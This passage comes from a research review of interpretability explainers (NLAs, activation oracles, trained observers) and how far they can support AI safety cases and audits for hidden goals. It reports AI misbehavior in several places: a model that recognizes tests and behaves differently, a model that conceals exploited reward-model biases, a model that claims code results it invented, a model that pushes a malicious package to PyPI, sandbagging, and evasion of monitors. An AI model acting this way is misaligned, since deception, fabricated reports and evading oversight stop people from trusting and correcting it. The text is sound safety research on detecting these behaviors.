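No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model and with more tool calls. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

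The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never connected them. The NLA's text stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that had an effect. The text could also mislead the observer. When a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

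These tools have done better in audits of models with a planted motive or secret, where an auditor can look for content in the activations that doesn't appear in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part of the prompt mattered. The test also doesn't cover steering, because observers were only allowed to read activations, since altering them would come close to running the experiment.

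NLAs might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. To examine this, the researchers took four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the planned rhyme with "rabbit". They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In at least 60 percent of attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had revealed. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, but in these the NLA mostly corroborated an explanation that was easy to guess.

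### Training on the results of the edits

The same experiments can teach a model to predict its own behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each to predict whether a given edit would change what it had just done. On new cases, including conversations from an automated safety-testing tool not used in training, both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 when it read the same transcripts.

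The skill also carried over, unevenly, to planted hints, which the training data didn't target. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral question, it predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where removing the hint did change the answer and 9 percent of the cases where it didn't. With hints on factual questions, the figures were 83 and 53 percent.

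Training on open-ended explanations raised the larger model's accuracy from 59 to 68 percent at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new cases from CHIVE, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

The models learned to imitate the investigator's written reports and weren't rewarded for explanations that helped an observer, so this isn't a direct test of simulatability as a reward. Imitation teaches a model the form and level of detail of a good causal explanation, even when the model can't identify the cause. The yes-or-no training directly penalizes each wrong prediction.

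### A separate role for answering questions

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, in which the model answers questions about itself by describing the assistant in the third person. Separating the roles lets developers reward the observer only for accuracy while still training the assistant to be helpful. Additional training keeps the assistant close to its original behavior.

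The observer first learns to answer questions about what the assistant will do and about hidden instructions that shaped a response, such as an order to talk like a pirate. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on harder questions, including some that involve CHIVE-style edits. The observer states the probability that the behavior will occur, and its reward depends on how close that probability is to the measured rate.

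The observer had an average AUC of 0.907 on five kinds of misbehavior it hadn't been trained on, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. The average was 0.864 for a model trained for general honesty, 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript, 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.776 for simply asking the assistant.

Most of the observer's advantage seems to come from the first stage, which alone produced an AUC of 0.904. Reinforcement learning helped more when the observer reasoned before answering, raising its score from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its score without reasoning. The tests covered only one model and yes-or-no questions, with just 40 examples of cheating. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the observer's prose explanations.

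The paper advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The two roles share weights, and training one already affects the other. Asking the assistant directly worked much better after observer training, with an AUC of 0.892.

### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

If a model's self-explanations draw on its internal state, the model should explain itself better than an outsider with the same evidence. The results conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. In the oversight study, two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But lack of access to the assistant's internals can't fully explain these low scores, because the outside model that read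 only the transcript scored 0.828.

In *Would this change your answer?*, by contrast, Qwen and Llama models trained on each other's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the models themselves did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behavior from their records better than those models did from the same records, with an average correlation of 0.28 versus 0.19.

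The most direct evidence of a link between explanations and internal states comes from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a hint would change its answer, using correct answers recorded before training. The model's behavior drifted slightly during training. On multiple-choice questions where its old and new behavior differed, its explanations matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time, even though the answers it trained on described the old behavior. This happened only when training also kept the model's behavior close to the original.

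Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one prompt to another. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the restraint on its behavior. This is good evidence that the answer and the explanation share some internal information, but not that the explanation describes the computation, because it covers only whether the answer would change. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has full access to its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can be good at predicting itself without explicit awareness of how it processes information.

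Simulatability can't distinguish between computations that produce the same behavior. Suppose one model multiplies two-digit numbers digit by digit and another has memorized every product. The explanation "I multiply the digits and carry" predicts both models' answers perfectly but is true of only one. Explanations of motives have the same problem. If a model refuses dangerous requests only because it has detected a test, "I refuse because the request is dangerous" will predict its behavior correctly until it gets a dangerous request that doesn't look like a test.

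## What can a safety case rest on explanations from a trained explainer?

A safety case can use a trained explainer to suggest what auditors should investigate and to support findings that other evidence confirms. If the explainer reports no dangerous goal, that is not yet strong evidence that the model has none, because nobody knows how often explainers miss such goals when they arise naturally.

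### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't sabotage the code it writes, and offers as evidence 5,000 explanations of the model's activations, none of which mentions sabotage. These explanations support the claim only if a model planning sabotage would represent the plan in its activations, the auditors sampled the activations where the plan would appear, and the explainer would have put the plan into words.

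Developers now publish documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 bases its argument on experience with earlier models, an assessment of the model's alignment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. Explanations of a model's internals still play a small part in these arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the parts of AI safety cases, lists more than twenty core sources for evidence from testing and six for mechanistic evidence.

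An explanation can contribute to a safety case in three ways, which require different things of the explainer.

| Use | What the argument needs | How training on a proxy score can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to investigate | Another method can test the suggestion | The explainer produces false leads and omits good ones |
| Supporting a finding | The explanation would probably have been different if the finding were false | The explainer guesses from the same clues as the other evidence |
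| Showing that a danger is absent | The explainer would probably have mentioned the danger | The explainer omits dangers that contribute little to its score |

### A lead from unexpected Russian replies

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that received a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which might have been the cue. But the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each involving a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

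The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Removing the examples and retraining the model would have been a stronger test of the cause, but the discovery didn't depend on trusting the explanations. If the suspicion had been wrong, the researchers would have lost only the time spent searching.

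However, the NLA may not have been necessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, older Claude models could often guess the causes of four behaviors, including this one, from a description. Asking a language model for guesses takes far less compute than training an NLA, though someone must first notice and describe the behavior.

### Confirming what an explanation suggests

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Some also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

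They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature in a learned dictionary contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. This is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead the user, which would matter more in a safety case.

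A second method adds less evidence the more it shares the explainer's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of models have a hidden goal, and that an explainer reports one in 60 percent of the models that have it and 10 percent of those that don't. A report raises the probability of a hidden goal from 5 to 24 percent. If a second method with the same error rates also reports a hidden goal, and its errors are unrelated to the explainer's, the probability rises to about 65 percent. If the two methods always make the same errors, it stays at 24 percent. A verbalizer that infers a motive from the user's words could easily share its errors with a judge that reads the same words in the transcript.

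A more independent check is usually to change the situation and observe what the model does. Anthropic did this after an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried hard to upload a malicious package to the public software repository PyPI. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. The explanation here came from the model's own written reasoning, but the same check works for a trained explainer's account of a belief.

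### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so undetected awareness weakens a safety case that relies on the test results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test awareness in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an NLA explanation for each token, and used a language model to judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one explanation did. The language model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

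By this measure, test awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. According to Anthropic, the rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding. It was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations from claude.ai.

The comparison with real coding use covers 50 transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The method flagged two of them (4 percent), both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent, so a result just above 5 percent is hard to tell from the background rate, but 26 percent is clearly higher.

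The comparison with deployment, the steering experiment and the more realistic prompts described earlier were the three manipulations meant to change how strongly the model suspected a test. One of the realistic prompts turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11 rewritten evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

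Šekrst and Geld object to the steering results on the grounds that the state may only represent artificial-looking prompts. This objection applies to all three manipulations, but it matters less for a safety case than it seems. If the model can internally distinguish tests from real use, its behavior could depend on that distinction, whether or not the state counts as a belief. A reviewer needs to know whether the behavior does depend on it, and one way to find out is to suppress the state and measure whether the model behaves worse.

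Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give reasons not to just ask the model whether it was being tested. A follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and the answer is useful only if the model is honest. They speculate that the verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives a single activation. It can still draw some, as the tests of verbalizers' own knowledge showed.

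In the one evaluation where Opus 4.6 often wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA measure detected this suspicion less often than the model expressed it. In that evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. The measure missed some cases partly because it samples tokens at random. If 40 of a response's 4,000 tokens express the suspicion, a sample of 50 includes at least one of them only about 40 percent of the time. But even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model suspects a test.

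### The auditing game

The best evidence that an NLA can help find a hidden motive comes from the audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained this model on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it did.

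The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the model was deliberately exploiting documented flaws in reward models. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Agents could win without searching the model's training data, and the NLA's training text didn't include the fabricated documents. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

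The NLA was less useful to agents that could search the right data. When they had only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fabricated documents almost at once, so the NLA gave them no advantage. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found. It mainly helped them connect those behaviors to a common cause, which would matter most to an outside auditor who can't see the training data.

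### What silence is worth

Even with the NLA, the auditors failed in at least 85 percent of attempts, so a single failure to find a motive is weak evidence that there is none. In general, let p be the probability of a dangerous goal before the audit, d the detection rate, and f the false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

In the earlier example, the prior risk is 5 percent, the detection rate is 60 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Among 1,000 models, 50 have the goal, and the audit misses 20 of them. It also finds nothing in 855 of the 950 harmless models. So 20 of the 875 models in which it finds nothing are dangerous, or about 2.3 percent.

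| Detection rate | Risk after the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 3.9% |
| 10% (same as false alarms) | 5.0% |

In the last row, the audit is no more likely to report a goal in a dangerous model than in a harmless one, so a report of no goal leaves the risk at 5 percent. Lowering the risk to 1 percent would require a detection rate of about 83 percent.

The argument therefore depends on the detection rate, which developers can measure only on models where they know the answer, usually because they planted the goal. If an audit detected 12 of 20 planted goals, the measured rate would be 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. The risk after an audit that found nothing would then be between 1.1 and 3.6 percent, even if natural goals were as easy to detect as planted ones.

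Hidden goals that arise naturally are probably harder to detect than planted ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, the kinds of tools that had helped find planted motives and secrets didn't help predict natural behaviors. Those behaviors weren't hidden goals, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for natural hidden goals, but it is a good reason not to assume that the rate for planted ones carries over.

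A single audit like those in the auditing game would add little to a safety case. Even if the auditor succeeded 15 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower a 5 percent risk only to about 4.3 percent. Ten audits with independent errors would lower it to about 1 percent, but if the verbalizer never puts a certain kind of goal into words, all ten will miss it. The 12 to 15 percent rate also comes from repeated audits of one model, so it measures how often an auditor found that model's motive, not how many different motives the method can find.

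Training on reconstruction also encourages omissions. The verbalizer gets the most reward for describing the subject and the latest words, so it may leave out a dangerous goal that affects the activation only slightly or only on rare inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that models can't verbalize some of the information in their activations. For instance, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to name the trigger phrase, even when other methods can detect it.

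Auditors also examine only part of a model's activity. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of an analysis that covers 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70 percent. The review recommends limiting the claim to what the analysis covered, for example the components with the highest attribution scores. An NLA audit should similarly state which model version, layer, transcripts and tokens it covered.

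### What developers and reviewers claim in 2026

Recent developer reports mostly use interpretability to find or interpret specific behaviors. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an investigator based on Claude that reads a transcript with the help of an NLA and looks for places where the NLA's explanations differ from what the model wrote. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that behavioral monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

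The card lists ten patterns. In one, the explanations describe the model as thinking that its environment is fake and that it is being tested on whether it refuses, but the model complies anyway. In another, the model invents something and the explanations indicate that it knows this. For example, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a game and reported that "in my runs" one version won decisively, though it had no way to run code in that session. The explanations described the results as invented, which a careful reader could also tell from the transcript. The NLA adds the claim that the model knew, and the card describes no separate test of that claim.

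Anthropic concludes that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. The method is a reasonable way to look for problems in flagged transcripts, but it doesn't provide strong evidence about the released model or unflagged transcripts. The card's description of the method gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Anthropic also doesn't treat the NLA results as proof of safety in its overall risk rating. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

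Other claims concern what the model was aware of when it acted. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they were transgressive. Because such a finding counts against the model, accepting it too readily is safer than accepting a reassuring one too readily. It can still lead developers to choose the wrong remedy if the model was actually confused about what the user had authorized.

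The main reason to look inside models is that behavioral tests are limited. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes three counter-cases that outside reviewers wrote against Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). In one, the reviewers argued that the test results don't show these abilities are absent, because the tests of situational awareness were narrow and the developer hadn't ruled out sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Another reason for concern is that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

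*Position* (2026) similarly argues that behavioral tests can't establish the absence of hidden objectives, because they measure only what a model does in the test environment. It also considers the objection that mechanistic evidence may be just as fragile and only look more like a causal explanation. It replies that regulators should ask developers to support narrower claims if they can't make such evidence reproducible. That seems the right response for trained explainers too. The weakness of behavioral tests is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't make an explainer's explanations more accurate.

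Official bodies take oversight seriously but don't treat any one method as sufficient. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, describes safety as increasingly dependent on the ability to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. AISI has also run an auditing game to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, the kind of measurement an argument from silence requires.

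Outside reviewers may also accept a conclusion but question the reasoning for it. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. Both endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that a 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. That dispute was about a staff survey, not interpretability, but reviewers can scrutinize an explainer's error rates in the same way.

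### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask for results from a scorer that the explainer didn't train with. EVAL-X exposed selectors whose own predictors had learned a code, and replacing the reconstructor exposed private codes in text explanations. If the explanations score well only with the scorer used in training, the information may not be in their ordinary meaning.

The reviewer also needs to know how often individual claims are true, with separate figures for broad themes, specific details and claims about the model's reasoning, because an average would hide large differences between them. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting which state an explanation identifies separately from what it says the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model. They would also treat the rate of false claims about the input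 as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. This is a sensible precaution, but the true error rate could be lower, so it can't replace testing a sample of those claims directly.

To show that an explainer adds anything, developers should run the same investigator on the same transcripts with and without it. Both runs should get the same amount of time and computation, since an agent that spends longer on a transcript may notice more. If both runs find the same problems, the safety case can't count the explainer as a second source of evidence.

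When a safety case claims that a danger is absent, the reviewer should ask how often the audit detects each of several kinds of planted goal, and how often it raises a false alarm on comparable models without one. Developers should plant the goals in different ways, including some that leave few unusual traces, and fix the audit procedure before running it. Ideally, an outside group would choose some of the goals and keep them secret from the people who build the explainer. A procedure adjusted until it catches a known set of goals may do much worse on new goals.

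Finally, developers should disclose what the explainer was trained on. For an NLA, this includes who or what wrote the warm-start summaries, whether the verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, and whether the planted goals or the test questions appeared in its training data. They should also disclose whether the explainer's output ever influenced the target model's training. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that rewarding a model for activations that the explainer describes as harmless would weaken the explanations as evidence, because the model could learn to produce such activations without becoming any safer.
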